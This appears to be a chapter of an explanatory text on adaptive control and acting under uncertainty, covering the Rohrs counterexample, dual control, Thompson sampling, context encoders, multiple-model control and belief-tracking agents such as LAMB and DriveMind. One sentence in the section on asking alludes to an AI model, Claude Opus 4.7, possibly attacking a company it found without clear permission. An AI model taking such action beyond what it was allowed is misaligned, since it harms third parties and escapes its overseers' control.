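The cart's distance from its lane doubles at every step unless it steers, and one unit of steering actually moves it by one unit. The cart estimates this effect as b and steers back by 2/b times its distance, which is exactly right if b is 1. While this works well, the cart stays within about a millimetre of its lane and makes tiny corrections, so its measurements are mostly sensor noise and contain little information about the effect of steering. If the estimator also discounts old data, as it must if the context can change, it gradually loses what it learned, and b starts to wander.

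Nothing visible happens until b falls below 2/3. At 0.6, the cart over-corrects so much that each step takes it to the other side of the lane, 4/3 times as far away as before. An error of one millimetre becomes ten centimetres in 16 steps. In swings this large, the effect of steering far exceeds the noise, so the estimator soon brings b back to about 1. The cart then settles and the next quiet period begins. The estimate does correct itself, as the defender promised, but it needs the swings to do so.

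Engineers have several remedies. They can vary the cart's path so that the data stay informative, with some loss of accuracy. They can stop updating b when the movements are too small to learn from, although the cart then can't detect a gradual change in its steering. Or they can confine b to a range in which the cart is stable, as Bošković and Han do with their parameter. For this cart, a range from 0.8 to 1.5 would prevent the bursts, but the designer has to know in advance that the true value lies inside it.

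### The Rohrs counterexample

In the early 1980s, Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed that adaptive controllers with a proof of stability could become unstable because of small features the proofs left out. Their controller adjusted its settings directly, without first estimating a model, but it also relied on a simple model having the right form.

In the designer's model, the output y changes at a rate of −y + 2u, where u is the input. The controller sets u to g times the command minus k times the measured output. The designer wants the output to follow the command with a lag of a third of a second. If the model is right, k = 1 and g = 1.5 achieve this, and a larger k would make the system faster without ever making it unstable.

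The real system also has fast internal dynamics that die out in a fraction of a second. They delay the response, which hardly matters at k = 1, but when k is large the controller reacts strongly to delayed information and overshoots. With the dynamics that Rohrs and colleagues used, the whole system is stable only if 229 + 458k < 31 × 259, so k has to stay below about 17.

If the command is constant, the output settles at the right value whenever g = k + 0.5, so k = 1 with g = 1.5 works, and so does k = 16 with g = 16.5. We can't distinguish these pairs from the data, just as we couldn't determine the shop's demand curve from its sales at one price.

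A small, steady wobble in the sensor pushes the settings along this line. The adaptive rule raises k in proportion to the measured output times the error, the difference between the measured and desired output. Both contain the wobble, so their product includes its square, which is never negative. On average k keeps rising, and g rises with it to hold the output at the right level. The system appears to work well until k passes 17, when it starts to oscillate out of control.

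A command that varies slowly would help, because a controller with k = 16 follows changes much faster than one with k = 1, and the data could then tell them apart. Fast variation would be a mistake, since it would excite the very dynamics that the model omits. Engineers can also make the controller adapt slowly, ignore errors no larger than the sensor noise, pull k gently back towards a safe value, or cap it well below 17. All of these need some knowledge from outside the loop, such as how large the noise is or how fast a signal can vary before the model fails. (A further remedy, keeping several models, gives up the single estimate.)

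### Actions that also inform

The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described the underlying problem in 1960 and called it dual control. An agent controlling an unknown system has to do well now while also learning about the system so that it can do better later. For example, someone driving an unfamiliar car may brake a little harder than necessary on an empty road to find out how the brakes respond.

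A certainty-equivalent agent, like the household that plans by anticipated utility, gives the second purpose no value. An agent that allows for its uncertainty only in the current step may do no better. In Brainard's problem, the agent wanted a result of 1 from an action u whose effect b was 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. Suppose it now has ten attempts, and its sensor can distinguish two results only if they differ by at least 1.1. The possible results, 0.5u and 1.5u, differ by u, so the agent learns b only if u is at least 1.1.

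| Approach | First action | Expected cost of first attempt | Learns b? | Expected cost of ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the mean | 1.0 | 0.25 | No | 2.50 |
| Allow for uncertainty in this step only | 0.8 | 0.20 | No | 2.00 |
| Dual control | 1.1 | 0.31 | Yes | 0.31 |

The dual controller does worst on the first attempt and makes no errors after that. It also acts more strongly than the other two controllers, even though uncertainty about an action's effect was a reason for caution when there was only one attempt.

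Feldbaum showed that dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step, gives the optimal dual controller in principle, but the calculation is usually far too large because the agent has to plan for every state it might reach and everything it might believe when it gets there. With only three possible actions and three possible observations at each step, there are 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, possible ten-step sequences. If actions and observations vary continuously, there are infinitely many possible beliefs and the agent has to approximate them.

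Designers therefore settle for simpler methods. Some add random variation to the actions, as in the linear-quadratic problem, some add a bonus for actions that should reduce uncertainty, and some plan only a few steps ahead. The difficulty of dual control is the best practical argument for certainty equivalence, but it doesn't justify giving information a value of zero, because the shop can try another price for a day without dynamic programming.

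### One draw per episode

Thompson sampling is one of the simplest ways to make an agent explore. Before each episode, the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior. It acts as if that hypothesis were true until the episode ends, then updates the posterior. The more uncertain the agent is, the more its chosen hypothesis tends to vary between episodes.

In the earlier example, one lever pays out half the time and the other, unknown lever pays either 90% of the time or never. An agent that gives the good case a probability of 0.2 and uses Thompson sampling, with each pull as an episode, tries the unknown lever about once in five pulls. If the lever pays, the agent knows it is the good one. If it doesn't, the probability of the good case falls to about 2%, and the agent seldom tries again.

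The method's weakness is that the agent doesn't plan to learn within an episode. Suppose a cart has to find a charger in one of four equally likely bays, and each trip is long enough to visit them all. An agent that plans over its whole posterior visits the bays in turn and always finds the charger on the first trip. An agent that draws one bay and commits to it for the whole trip needs 2.5 trips on average. If a notice at the entrance gives the charger's location, the planning agent reads it first. The sampling agent drives past, because it plans as if the charger were certain to be in the bay it drew. For the same reason, it would never test its brakes on the icy floor.

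Rakelly and colleagues adapted this idea in PEARL, a machine learning method published in 2019. PEARL represents the context as a short vector of numbers, usually written z, rather than listing hypotheses, and starts with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) belief about z. It draws a z, acts on it for an episode, and uses the experience to narrow the belief before drawing again. VariBAD, a later related method, gives the policy the mean and spread of the belief instead of a draw, so the policy can learn to explore within an episode. This brings it closer to planning over the whole posterior, although both the belief and the plan are learned approximations.

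### How a context encoder works

PEARL and VariBAD both contain a context encoder, a learned component that turns recent experience into an estimate of the context, z. This experience is typically a window of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and what followed. The policy chooses an action based on the current state and z.

The training determines what z contains. In *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) train an encoder that outputs z, here eight numbers, together with a second network that predicts the next change in the state from the current state, the action and z. The prediction improves only if z carries information about the dynamics, so the encoder learns to extract that information.

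An agent can act on a single estimate and still account for how reliable that estimate is. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings*, Han and Feng (2026) use a PEARL-style encoder and a policy that acts on the mean of its belief about z. Their agent also learns the range of safety costs that may follow each action. While it has little experience of its new environment, it judges actions by the costs in the worse part of that range. As its estimate of z improves, it includes more of the range and becomes less cautious.

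Han and Feng tested the agent in simulated environments that differed from those in training. In a navigation task with a cost limit of 10, it incurred an average cost of 8.9 and earned a reward of 50. Domain randomisation, which trains one policy on many varied environments and gives it no estimate of the context, earned 83 but incurred a cost of 36. When they removed the adjustable caution, the agent exceeded the limit at first and came back under it as its estimate improved.

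The safety guarantee covers expected cost and assumes that the real environment lies within the range of the training environments. It applies only once the agent has collected a minimum amount of experience, so the first steps depend on a level of caution calibrated in simulation.

The problem returns when the context changes during operation, because an encoder's window contains only past transitions. With a window of ten transitions, a cart that rolled onto ice three steps ago still has seven transitions from the dry floor in its estimate. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) argues that a system that eventually adapts can still be unsafe if it recovers too slowly. The paper's agent forecasts how far its context estimate will move and compares this with the changes from which it recovered safely in training. If the forecast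 is larger, the agent tightens its safety limit and blocks risky actions before the change arrives. In a simulated motorway merge, this reduced safety violations mainly in the short periods around context changes. The test was extreme, since the traffic conditions had a 50% chance of changing at every step.

### Point-estimate encoders against the alternatives

*Observations Meet Actions* (Gu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of encoder types, testing eight methods on six simulated control tasks. One task was to balance a pole on a cart, and the other five involved walking or running robots. At the start of each episode, the simulator multiplied certain masses (and, for the pole, its length) by a hidden factor that stayed fixed throughout. The factor ranged from 0.75 to 2 in training and from 0.5 to 2.5 in the tests. All the methods used the same underlying learning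 algorithm, and those that estimated the context all had a window of ten steps.

The point-estimate method trains a network to predict the hidden parameters by minimizing squared error, then gives that single prediction to the policy. A second method skips estimation and gives the raw ten-step history to the policy. PEARL forms a Gaussian belief about z.

Gu and colleagues propose the fourth method, BCPO. Its encoder also produces a Gaussian belief. Training moves the codes of windows from the same context closer together and those from different contexts further apart, while a penalty limits how much other detail the encoder keeps. The penalty starts small so that the policy can learn from rich information, then grows during training.

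The scores are average returns on the test contexts after 500,000 training steps, over five runs.

| Method | CartPole | Hopper | Walker | Cheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 10 | 31 | 32 | −150 | −4 | 101 |
| Raw history | 419 | 1,477 | 1,742 | 2,178 | 102 | 698 |
| PEARL | 296 | 1,104 | 1,559 | 976 | 1,741 | 1,876 |
| BCPO | 365 | 1,234 | 1,652 | 3,129 | 1,965 | 2,106 |
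| Domain randomisation | 384 | 1,266 | 1,716 | 2,450 | 1,685 | 2,018 |

The point-estimate method failed at every task. Gu and colleagues explain that it treats the context as known once the encoder has processed the window. The policy learns to rely on the predicted context, which is biased in the tests. Acting on a wrong context leads the policy to states that were absent from the predictor's training, where the predictions are even worse, so the errors compound.

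This may partly explain the failure, but the failure is too complete for this to be the only cause. More than 60% of the test range lies inside the training range, so an agent that failed only on unfamiliar masses should still have scored fairly well on average. A policy that learned to ignore the prediction would also be much like one trained with domain randomisation, which scored 384, while the point-estimate method scored 10. Something probably went wrong in the joint training as well. BCPO and the point-estimate method differ in their training objectives and choice of training contexts as well as in how they represent uncertainty, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of using a point estimate.

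Gu and colleagues write that BCPO dominates five of the six tasks, but in their table it leads only on Cheetah, Ant and Humanoid. A policy given the raw history did best on CartPole and Hopper, and a method that schedules its training contexts by difficulty did best on Walker. Domain randomisation, which does not estimate the context, also beat BCPO on all three of those tasks. The raw-history policy did badly on Ant and Humanoid, probably because the history is so large. A single Humanoid state has 348 numbers, so ten steps give the policy thousands of inputs, most of them irrelevant to the context.

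Gu and colleagues also prove that an encoder can let the policy do as well as one given the true context, if the window identifies the context without error. In their counterexample, which lacks this condition, two contexts are equally likely, the reward is 1 for the right action and −1 for the wrong one, and a signal indicates the true context with probability p. If p is 0.9, an encoder that passes on the exact posterior lets the agent earn 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, and no encoder can raise this to 1. The missing information has to come from a longer window, a more informative action or another source.

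### An estimate between two real contexts

PEARL turns each transition in the window into a Gaussian guess about z and multiplies the guesses together. The product is always another Gaussian, so it has only one peak even if the evidence points to two separate possibilities.

Suppose a cart's steering is either normal, which the encoder represents as z = 1, or wired backwards, represented as z = −1. If five transitions suggest 1 and five suggest −1, each with a variance of 1, the product of the ten Gaussians is centred on 0 with a variance of only 0.1. This puts most of the probability near a cart whose steering does nothing, which is not one of the two possibilities. The correct posterior would give each wiring a probability of one half. A well-trained encoder could reduce the overconfidence by assigning a very wide Gaussian to any ambiguous transition, but the product would still peak at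 0.

Benad and colleagues argue that Gaussian structure of this kind can average distinct contexts together, and that no average is useful when two contexts require opposite actions. They instead use z to generate some of the policy's weights, rather than adding z to its inputs. A change in z can then reverse the policy's response to a state, whereas an ordinary network would have to learn the reversal indirectly.

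They built a set of test environments in which a hidden setting reverses or swaps the controls, and others in which only quantities such as gravity vary. On contexts not used in training, their method scored 58.1% higher on average than domain randomisation and 11.5% higher than a standard method that received the true context as an input. Better inference can't explain the second gain, because the standard method was given the context, so a good part of the benefit must come from how the policy uses z.

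These averages don't test the claim about Gaussian beliefs in isolation. The new method can also still average over hypotheses, because its encoder learns by minimising squared prediction error. When the window leaves both wirings equally likely, the prediction with the least squared error is still that steering has no effect. Benad and colleagues acknowledge that short, noisy windows can lead an agent to select the wrong mode. A small test movement of the steering would show which wiring is present, but the agent has to make it before it needs to turn.

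### Tests that hardly need an encoder

An agent may score well on varied environments without having worked out its context. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, measure how much knowing the true context would improve a prediction of the next state from the current state and action. They call this predictive headroom. If it is close to zero, a context encoder can barely improve that prediction.

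In one of Smirnov and colleagues' environments, an agent moves around a small walled grid while a hidden wind pushes it. Knowing the wind provides 0.87 nats of information per step, averaged evenly over the grid. (Learning which of four equally likely options is true provides 1.39 nats.) But the wind soon blows the agent against a wall and can't push it any further, so the figure is 0.62 nats at the places the agent visits. The agent's position is also a clue to the wind, since an agent at the east wall has probably met a wind from the west. Once they take this into account, the headroom is 0.08 nats.

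A second environment, where the context was the chance that an action fails, had low headroom for a simpler reason. Its possible contexts produced such similar results that knowing the true one was worth only 0.06 nats per step, averaged evenly over the grid and the available actions. In the windy grid, headroom rose from 0.08 to 0.72 when the researchers moved the agent to a random position every two steps, which removed most of the clues.

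Their three environments were synthetic, the agents acted at random, and the researchers did not test any published benchmark. A trained agent visits different states from a random one, and a small gain in prediction may still matter for a decision. Their result therefore doesn't show that the tasks in the BCPO study were too easy. But those tasks varied mainly mass, which Benad and colleagues give as an example of a context where one policy can do well across all values. Domain randomisation also did well on these tasks, so high scores on them are weak evidence that an agent can distinguish contexts that call for opposite actions.

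### Asking instead of testing

The quickest way to learn the context is often to ask someone who knows it. Asking is a form of probing, and it is worth doing only if some possible answer would change what the agent does.

Suppose the earlier cart, with a 10% chance of ice, can't test its brakes but can ask a worker about the floor. If the worker is right 90% of the time, the answer "dry" lowers the probability of ice to 1.2%, and the cart can drive fast. The answer "icy" raises it to 50%, and the cart drives slowly. Asking has an expected value of 7.0 before counting the delay, compared with 5.8 for driving slowly without asking, so the cart should ask if the delay lowers that value by less than 1.2.

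If the worker is right only 80% of the time, the answer "dry" leaves a 2.7% chance of ice. Driving fast is worthwhile only below 1.9%, so the cart drives slowly whatever the worker answers, and asking has no value. The worker has to be right more than 85% of the time for a single answer to be useful. The agent therefore has to consider how reliable its source is as well as how uncertain it is itself.

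An agent that acts on its best estimate has no reason to test that estimate or ask about it. It may also miss when a question is needed, because a single estimate doesn't show that another reading was possible. An agent can also fail by asking about every uncertainty, including those that don't affect what it does, which takes up the time of the people it is meant to help.

Some facts, such as whether Claude Opus 4.7 had permission to attack the company it found, can be learned only by asking, not by experiment.

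### When the probe is the danger

The brake test on the icy floor was worth taking because it could do no harm. Suppose instead that braking on ice carries some chance of a skid that ends in the full loss of 200. The expected value of the test then falls from 8.4 by about 0.2 for every percentage point of that chance. Once the chance passes 13%, driving slowly without a test is better, even though the test is still just as informative.

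Random exploration is hard to defend in such cases because it takes harmful actions as readily as harmless ones. Han and Feng give unsafe exploration as one reason developers train control systems in simulators before using them on real roads. Thompson sampling has a similar problem, since an agent that draws "dry" tests that hypothesis by driving at full speed. Even a carefully chosen test can do harm if the model used to choose it is wrong, as a fast test signal can in Rohrs's system.

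A smaller test can sometimes avoid the danger. The cart can brake at walking pace, where a skid does no damage, and speed up in stages if the wheels grip. Each test then provides less information, because grip at walking pace only partly predicts how the cart will stop from full speed.

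## Running several models side by side

An agent that can't safely test its hypotheses can still prepare for more than one of them by keeping a bank of models, each with its own controller, rather than adjusting a single model as it goes. It chooses which controllers to use based on its observations. Control engineers call this multiple-model adaptive control.

A bank can also avoid estimates that match no real situation. If the cart's steering may be wired backwards, an agent that gradually corrects a single estimate of the steering's effect from 1 to −1 must pass through 0, where no controller can work. A bank that contains only models of the two real wirings has no model with zero effect. *Multiple Model Adaptive Control With Mixing* (Kuipers and Ioannou, 2010) notes that engineers originally introduced switching between controllers to deal with this kind of failure.

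### Scoring the models

*Overcoming the limitations of adaptive control by means of logic-based switching*, by Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse, describes a common design. Every model receives the same actions and measurements and predicts the system's output. A monitor adds up each model's squared errors over time, and a supervisor selects the controller for the model with the smallest total.

The engineer can design each controller separately, with whatever method suits its model. In one simulation with 42 models, this freedom mattered because the system sometimes had natural damping that helped steady it. A standard controller cancelled this damping and then had to replace it. Controllers that left it alone performed just as well with control signals about a tenth as large.

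Other designs give each model a probability and update it by Bayes' theorem. Suppose a cart has a 0.7 probability of being empty and a 0.3 probability of being loaded. It brakes and rolls a long way. The likelihood of a roll of that length is 0.2 under the empty model and 0.6 under the loaded model. The products are 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and dividing each by their sum, 0.32, gives new probabilities of 0.44 for empty and 0.56 for loaded. A second long roll with the same likelihoods changes the probabilities to 0.21 and 0.79.

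These updates take little computation, since each model makes one prediction per step and the weights need only a few multiplications. But the bank can become large. If an engineer divides the range of each unknown quantity into four intervals, the bank needs four models for one quantity and may need 64 for three.

### Switching still acts on one model

After the first long roll, the cart assigns a probability of 0.56 to being loaded. If it keeps several models but uses only the top-scoring one for each decision, it now brakes exactly as it would if it were certain of the load. Hespanha and colleagues state that choosing the controller this way follows certainty equivalence.

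On the icy floor, a bank with a "dry" model at 0.9 and an "icy" model at 0.1 would select the dry controller and drive fast. Its expected value would be −11, the same as with no icy model at all. The cart would use the controller for ice, however good it was, only after starting to skid.

The bank lets the agent correct a mistake quickly. If the cart's load falls off, the agent can switch to the controller it already has for an empty cart instead of adjusting its estimate little by little. This is valuable when the agent can survive a few wrong steps.

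When two models fit about equally well, noise can make the supervisor switch back and forth between their controllers, and frequent switching can destabilise a system that either controller alone would keep stable. Designers therefore set a minimum time between switches, or require a new model to fit better than the current one by a clear margin. However, Kuipers and Ioannou point out that requiring a margin may keep an unsuitable controller in place when the true system lies near the boundary between two models.

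### When a blend of good actions is good

A controller can avoid abrupt switches by blending. It calculates an action from each model, multiplies it by that model's weight, and adds the results. With weights of 0.44 and 0.56, the cart's braking force would be 44% of the force for an empty cart plus 56% of the force for a loaded one. Every hypothesis then affects the action, and small changes in the weights change the action only slightly.

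The blend is sometimes the best choice, as when the sideways push is unknown and the loss is squared. Blending the best correction for each possible push then gives the opposite of the mean push, which minimizes the expected loss.

Blending the best actions under each hypothesis can do worse than acting on a point estimate when the effect of the action is uncertain. In Brainard's problem, where the agent wants a result of 1, the best action is 2 if the effect is 0.5 and 0.67 if it is 1.5. At even odds, the blend is 1.33, which has an expected squared error of 0.56, compared with 0.25 for acting on the mean effect and 0.20 for the best overall action. The blend is too strong because the best action for a weak effect is so large.

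With the reversed steering, blending the commands can work badly under every hypothesis. Suppose again that the cart's distance from its lane doubles at every step unless it steers. If the steering is normal, the cart should steer back by twice its distance, and if the wires are reversed, it should steer the other way by the same amount. At even odds the two commands cancel, so the cart doesn't steer and its distance keeps doubling. Both models make the same prediction when the cart doesn't steer, so the weights stay even. If one model has slightly more weight, the cart steers a little, and more as it drifts further, which eventually reveals the wiring, but by then the cart may be far from its lane.

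A blend is safe if the actions between the candidates are also acceptable. This is usually true of braking a little harder or more gently, but not of passing an obstacle on the left or the right. Even a safe blend may not be the best choice, because it combines actions that each suit one model without comparing other actions, such as the brake test, across all the models.

### How many models a system needs

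*Issues, Progress and New Results in Robust Adaptive Control* (Fekri, Athans and Pascoal, 2006) describes robust multiple-model adaptive control, in which the required performance determines how many models the bank needs. Each model covers a range of possible values instead of a single value, and its controller has to work throughout that range and tolerate some dynamics that the model leaves out.

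Fekri and colleagues' main example has two carts joined by a spring of unknown stiffness, between 0.25 and 1.75. The controller pushes the first cart to hold the second one still while a random force disturbs it. They first designed the best single controller for the whole range of stiffness, then the best controller for each exact value. They scored each design by how strongly it was guaranteed to suppress slow disturbances. The single controller scored 51, while the controllers designed for the exact stiffness scored close to 1,000.

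The designer then chooses how close the system must come to the ideal. Starting with the stiffest spring, the method widens the first interval until the best controller for that interval only just meets the requirement. It starts the next interval where the first one ends and continues until it has covered the whole range.

| Share of ideal performance | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
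| 70% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |

Going from one model to two brings a tenfold improvement. The last step in the table more than doubles the number of models but brings a gain of less than a third. Fekri and colleagues chose four models, which guaranteed a score of 694, about 14 times that of the single controller. They describe the expected gain as about 20 times, but that is the ratio for a spring whose stiffness is known exactly. They expected the second cart's typical movement to fall by a smaller factor, between two and five.

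In the simulations, the method blended the four controllers, weighting each by its probability. It identified the right interval in about 2 seconds when the stiffness was 1.65 and about 10 seconds when it was 0.3. At 0.405, just above the boundary at 0.40, it took about 50 seconds, but the second cart stayed almost as still as it would have with the correct controller from the start, because the controllers on both sides of the boundary worked at that stiffness. When Fekri and colleagues tried switching between controllers instead of blending them, errors were larger until the probabilities settled.

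They also forced the system to use a controller that was unstable for the true spring. The system recovered when this lasted 0.1 seconds, but one run in ten failed when it lasted 2.6 seconds, and all ten failed when it lasted 3.4 seconds. The system was otherwise stable in thousands of simulations, but there is no proof that it always will be. The procedure for choosing the models that predict the output also doesn't work for systems that are unstable without control.

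### When the noise is not what the models expect

The weights depend on the noise level assumed in each model. Suppose both models assume normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and their predictions miss a measurement by 2 and 1. The measurement is then about 4.5 times as likely under the second model. Now suppose the disturbances are ten times as large as assumed, and the predictions miss by 20 and 19. The calculated factor rises to about 300 million. With an assumed standard deviation of 10, it would be only 1.2. The next measurement may favour the first model just as strongly, so the weights jump back and forth on very weak evidence.

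When Fekri and colleagues raised the power of the disturbance a hundredfold, making it about ten times as large, the probabilities switched rapidly among the models and the bank did no better than the single fixed controller. In their experience, it often did worse under such conditions. Disturbances much smaller than expected can also cause trouble, because the system may move too little for the sensor readings to distinguish the models.

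Kuipers and Ioannou addressed this by including the noise level in each hypothesis. They added four models designed for the larger disturbance and kept the same four controllers. The extended bank identified both the spring and the noise level almost at once and performed well again. However, it needed twice as many models, and Kuipers and Ioannou warn that it may still perform poorly if the disturbance is far outside the levels it covers.

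Kuipers and Ioannou propose a mixing scheme that doesn't use the noise probabilities. It keeps a single running estimate of the unknown quantity and divides the possible values into overlapping intervals, each with its own controller. When the estimate is in only one interval, the scheme uses that interval's controller. When it is in an overlap, the scheme blends the outputs of the two controllers, with weights that change smoothly as the estimate moves. Both controllers suit the values in the overlap, so the scheme avoids blending incompatible actions.

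Kuipers and Ioannou prove that the error stays roughly proportional to the modelling error if the neglected dynamics are small enough. In a simple simulation, mixing was slightly more robust than a conventional adaptive controller with the same estimator, because the estimate could vary within an interval without changing the action. But the shares in this scheme are not probabilities. Kuipers and Ioannou call the method a form of certainty equivalence, and the agent still acts on one estimate when the evidence supports two distant values.

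### LAMB: one shared state and eight hypotheses

Engineers can list spring stiffnesses in advance, but an agent that searches a house for a laptop needs hypotheses about rooms, drawers and objects. In *LAMB*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) built such an agent from Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model. Such agents often keep either a full record of what has happened, which grows with every step, or a written summary, which may leave out something the agent later needs.

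LAMB instead stores its memory as lists of numbers. A shared state holds what the agent has learned, and eight other components represent competing accounts of what it hasn't seen. After each action, the system updates each component based on how well that component predicted the result. A trained network then reweights the components, so the weights do not come directly from Bayes' theorem.

The language model receives the eight components separately because averaging them could lose the connection between facts. Suppose a mug is either in the cabinet or in the sink, with a 50% chance of each. An agent that stores these two probabilities and treats them as independent gives a 25% chance to the mug being in both places and 25% to its being in neither. Keeping one hypothesis for each place avoids both mistakes. LAMB can represent the alternatives this way, although its training doesn't guarantee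 that it will.

Ding and colleagues tested LAMB in four simulated environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), ScienceWorld (experiments), BabyAI (following instructions in a grid) and Crafter (a survival game). They compared LAMB with PABU, which keeps a written summary; AgentEvol, which keeps the history; and a version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to use the full history. They also tested larger commercial models without fine-tuning, and Gemini-3-Flash did best among these. The table gives success rates for ALFWorld (within 30 actions) and ScienceWorld, and average progress for the other two, all as percentages.

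| Agent | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | BabyAI | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMB | 92.5 | 83.5 | 89.6 | 58.6 |
| PABU | 86.5 | 61.5 | 89.6 | 32.3 |
| AgentEvol | 88.0 | 39.5 | 89.2 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B with full history | 62.5 | 40.5 | 81.8 | 6.8 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 97.5 | 72.5 | 86.3 | 50.9 |

Extra computation during the task doesn't explain LAMB's lead over PABU. On ALFWorld, LAMB read about 4,000 tokens (pieces of text) per task and wrote 211, while PABU read about 5,000 and wrote 499. LAMB also took less than half as long as PABU, though AgentEvol was faster than both. But LAMB had extra help in training, when the simulator supplied hidden facts for it to learn to predict.

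To find out which parts mattered, Ding and colleagues retrained LAMB on ALFWorld with one part removed or replaced at a time.

| Version of LAMB | Solved within 30 actions | Solved within 50 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 92.5% | 95.5% |
| No shared state | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| No hidden facts in training | 86.5% | 92.0% |
| No separate hypotheses | 86.0% | 90.5% |
| No memory passed to the language model | 80.0% | 82.0% |
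| Memory without this structure | 46.5% | 51.5% |

Without the hypotheses, the agent completed 13 fewer of the 200 tasks within 30 actions, a drop of 6.5 percentage points. This is the best evidence that keeping them helps. A smaller memory may explain part of the drop, but in another test, halving or doubling the whole memory changed the result by at most two points. The unstructured version's poor result is much less informative. It did far worse than an agent with no memory, so its training probably failed.

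The hypotheses also account for less than half of LAMB's 30-point lead over the fine-tuned model with the full history. Even with no memory passed to its language model, LAMB solved 80% of the tasks within 30 actions, while the fine-tuned model solved 62.5%.

### DriveMind: hypotheses in words

*DriveMind* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps four weighted hypotheses about a traffic scene, written in ordinary language. One might be that a pedestrian near the kerb is about to cross, so the car should slow down. About twice a second, a model that processes both images and text rewrites each hypothesis to fit the latest camera image, then scores it from 1 to 10. A higher score increases the hypothesis's weight. A separate controller plans the car's path about ten times a second, using the latest hypotheses.

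On Bench2Drive, a simulated driving test with 220 short routes, DriveMind had a driving score of 81.4, compared with 68.5 for a version without belief tracking. It completed 54% of the routes successfully, compared with 41% for the other version. Its score was about 20 points higher at junctions without signals and in encounters with oncoming traffic, where the intentions of other drivers matter most. At junctions with signals, its score was 6 points higher, but its success rate was 4%, compared with 12%. On NAVSIM, which uses recorded traffic that doesn't react to the car, the overall gain was only 2.8 points.

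These results don't show how much of the gain came from keeping several hypotheses. The simpler version had one interpretation instead of four, but it also started over with each image. Carrying a single interpretation from one image to the next might have produced some of the gain. DriveMind also uses more computation, since it generates and scores every hypothesis. Updating four hypotheses took 120 milliseconds, compared with 74 for two. A fairer comparison would give the simpler version the same computing time, for example by letting it generate four new interpretations of each image and choose the best.

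With two hypotheses instead of four, the driving score was 70.0, barely above the simpler version's. But the two hypotheses started with only "go straight" and "stop", while the set of four also included slowing down and changing lanes. The improvement with four hypotheses may therefore have come from the extra manoeuvres rather than the number of hypotheses.

Shi and colleagues isolated the effect of the weights by keeping the hypotheses the same. The weighted choice matched an expert's manoeuvre 93% of the time, compared with 78% for equal weights and 64% for random ones. The scores contain useful information, but they are not probabilities of the evidence. The model is instructed to score how well a hypothesis fits what the car should do now, so a high score may mean that the described action is sensible, even if the description of the scene is unlikely.

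DriveMind also averages its hypotheses before it acts, whereas LAMB keeps them separate. DriveMind turns each hypothesis into a list of numbers and gives the path planner the weighted average. The planner was trained on such averages, so it may handle many of them well, but an average of "stop" and "change lanes" may still produce an unsafe path. Shi and colleagues also reported unstable results when they added belief tracking to other driving models.

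### When the hypotheses collapse into one

One hypothesis should often end up with nearly all the weight. Once LAMB's agent has found a bowl on the desk, all its hypotheses should place the bowl there. Collapse is a problem when the agent loses alternatives that it may need again later or that the evidence hasn't ruled out.

One cause is counting the same evidence repeatedly. Suppose two of DriveMind's hypotheses start with equal weight, and the scores favour one by a factor of 1.5 at each update. After five seconds, or ten updates, its weight is 58 times the other's. If the scene has hardly changed, the ten images contain little more information than one, and most of this confidence is unjustified.

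A hypothesis with a tiny weight can also take too long to recover when the context changes. If its weight has fallen to one in a million, it needs nine observations that each favour it by a factor of five before it has the largest weight. If the designer sets a minimum weight of 1%, it needs only three. But a controller that blends the actions suited to each hypothesis will then always include a little of the wrong action.

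When one hypothesis has too much of the weight, DriveMind draws a new set of four at random according to the weights. If that hypothesis has a weight of 97%, the new set will usually contain four copies of it. The system keeps one copy, rewrites the others as different interpretations, and gives all four the same weight. This restores variety but discards evidence, because the original hypothesis drops from 97% to 25% although nothing has counted against it. The software in the Tempe crash also discarded evidence when it changed an object's label. DriveMind at least keeps the earlier images, and it can score the same hypothesis highest again in the next round.

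Collapse is harder to detect in LAMB, whose hypotheses are not in words. Ding and colleagues passed each component through the language model separately and compared the ten words that each component made most likely. On average, two components shared about three of the ten, so they were not identical. But the test covered only 12 situations, and different words don't prove that the components describe different possible worlds.

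### When the true hypothesis is missing

The weights in a bank of models always sum to 1, so they show only how the models compare with one another. Suppose a model of an empty cart predicts that it will roll 10 metres after braking, and a model of a fully loaded cart predicts 20 metres, each with a typical error of 2 metres. The cart is actually half loaded and rolls 16 metres. That result is 12 times as likely under the full-load model, so after three such rolls, a bank that started with even weights gives that model more than 99.9% of the weight.

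An agent can detect the problem by monitoring the size of the errors separately from the weights. The 20-metre model missed by twice its typical error three times in a row, always in the same direction, which would be very unlikely if the model were correct. The mismatch may be harmless if the controller for a loaded cart works well enough at half load. Fekri and colleagues rely on this tolerance when they choose intervals that cover every stiffness the spring might have.

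No one can divide all possible traffic scenes into intervals in this way. DriveMind can write new hypotheses, but this helps only if its model generates the right one. Only the differences between scores affect DriveMind's weights, so if all four hypotheses score 2 out of 10, the weights are the same as if they had all scored 9. LAMB loses similar information when it subtracts the average from its prediction scores. Both systems could use the original scores to detect that none of their hypotheses fits.

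Fekri and colleagues suggest disconnecting the specialised controllers when the errors become abnormal and using the single fixed controller until the errors return to normal. In the two-cart system, the fixed controller is stable at every stiffness in the range, but switching to it would lose most of the performance.

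## Choosing for the worst case

That fixed controller comes from robust control, a branch of engineering that designs for the worst case. The engineer chooses a nominal model, usually the best estimate, and a set of other models around it, then looks for the controller whose worst result over the set is best. The cart that drove slowly on a possibly icy floor followed the same rule for a single action. The engineer doesn't need probabilities to apply the rule, but has to decide which models belong in the set.

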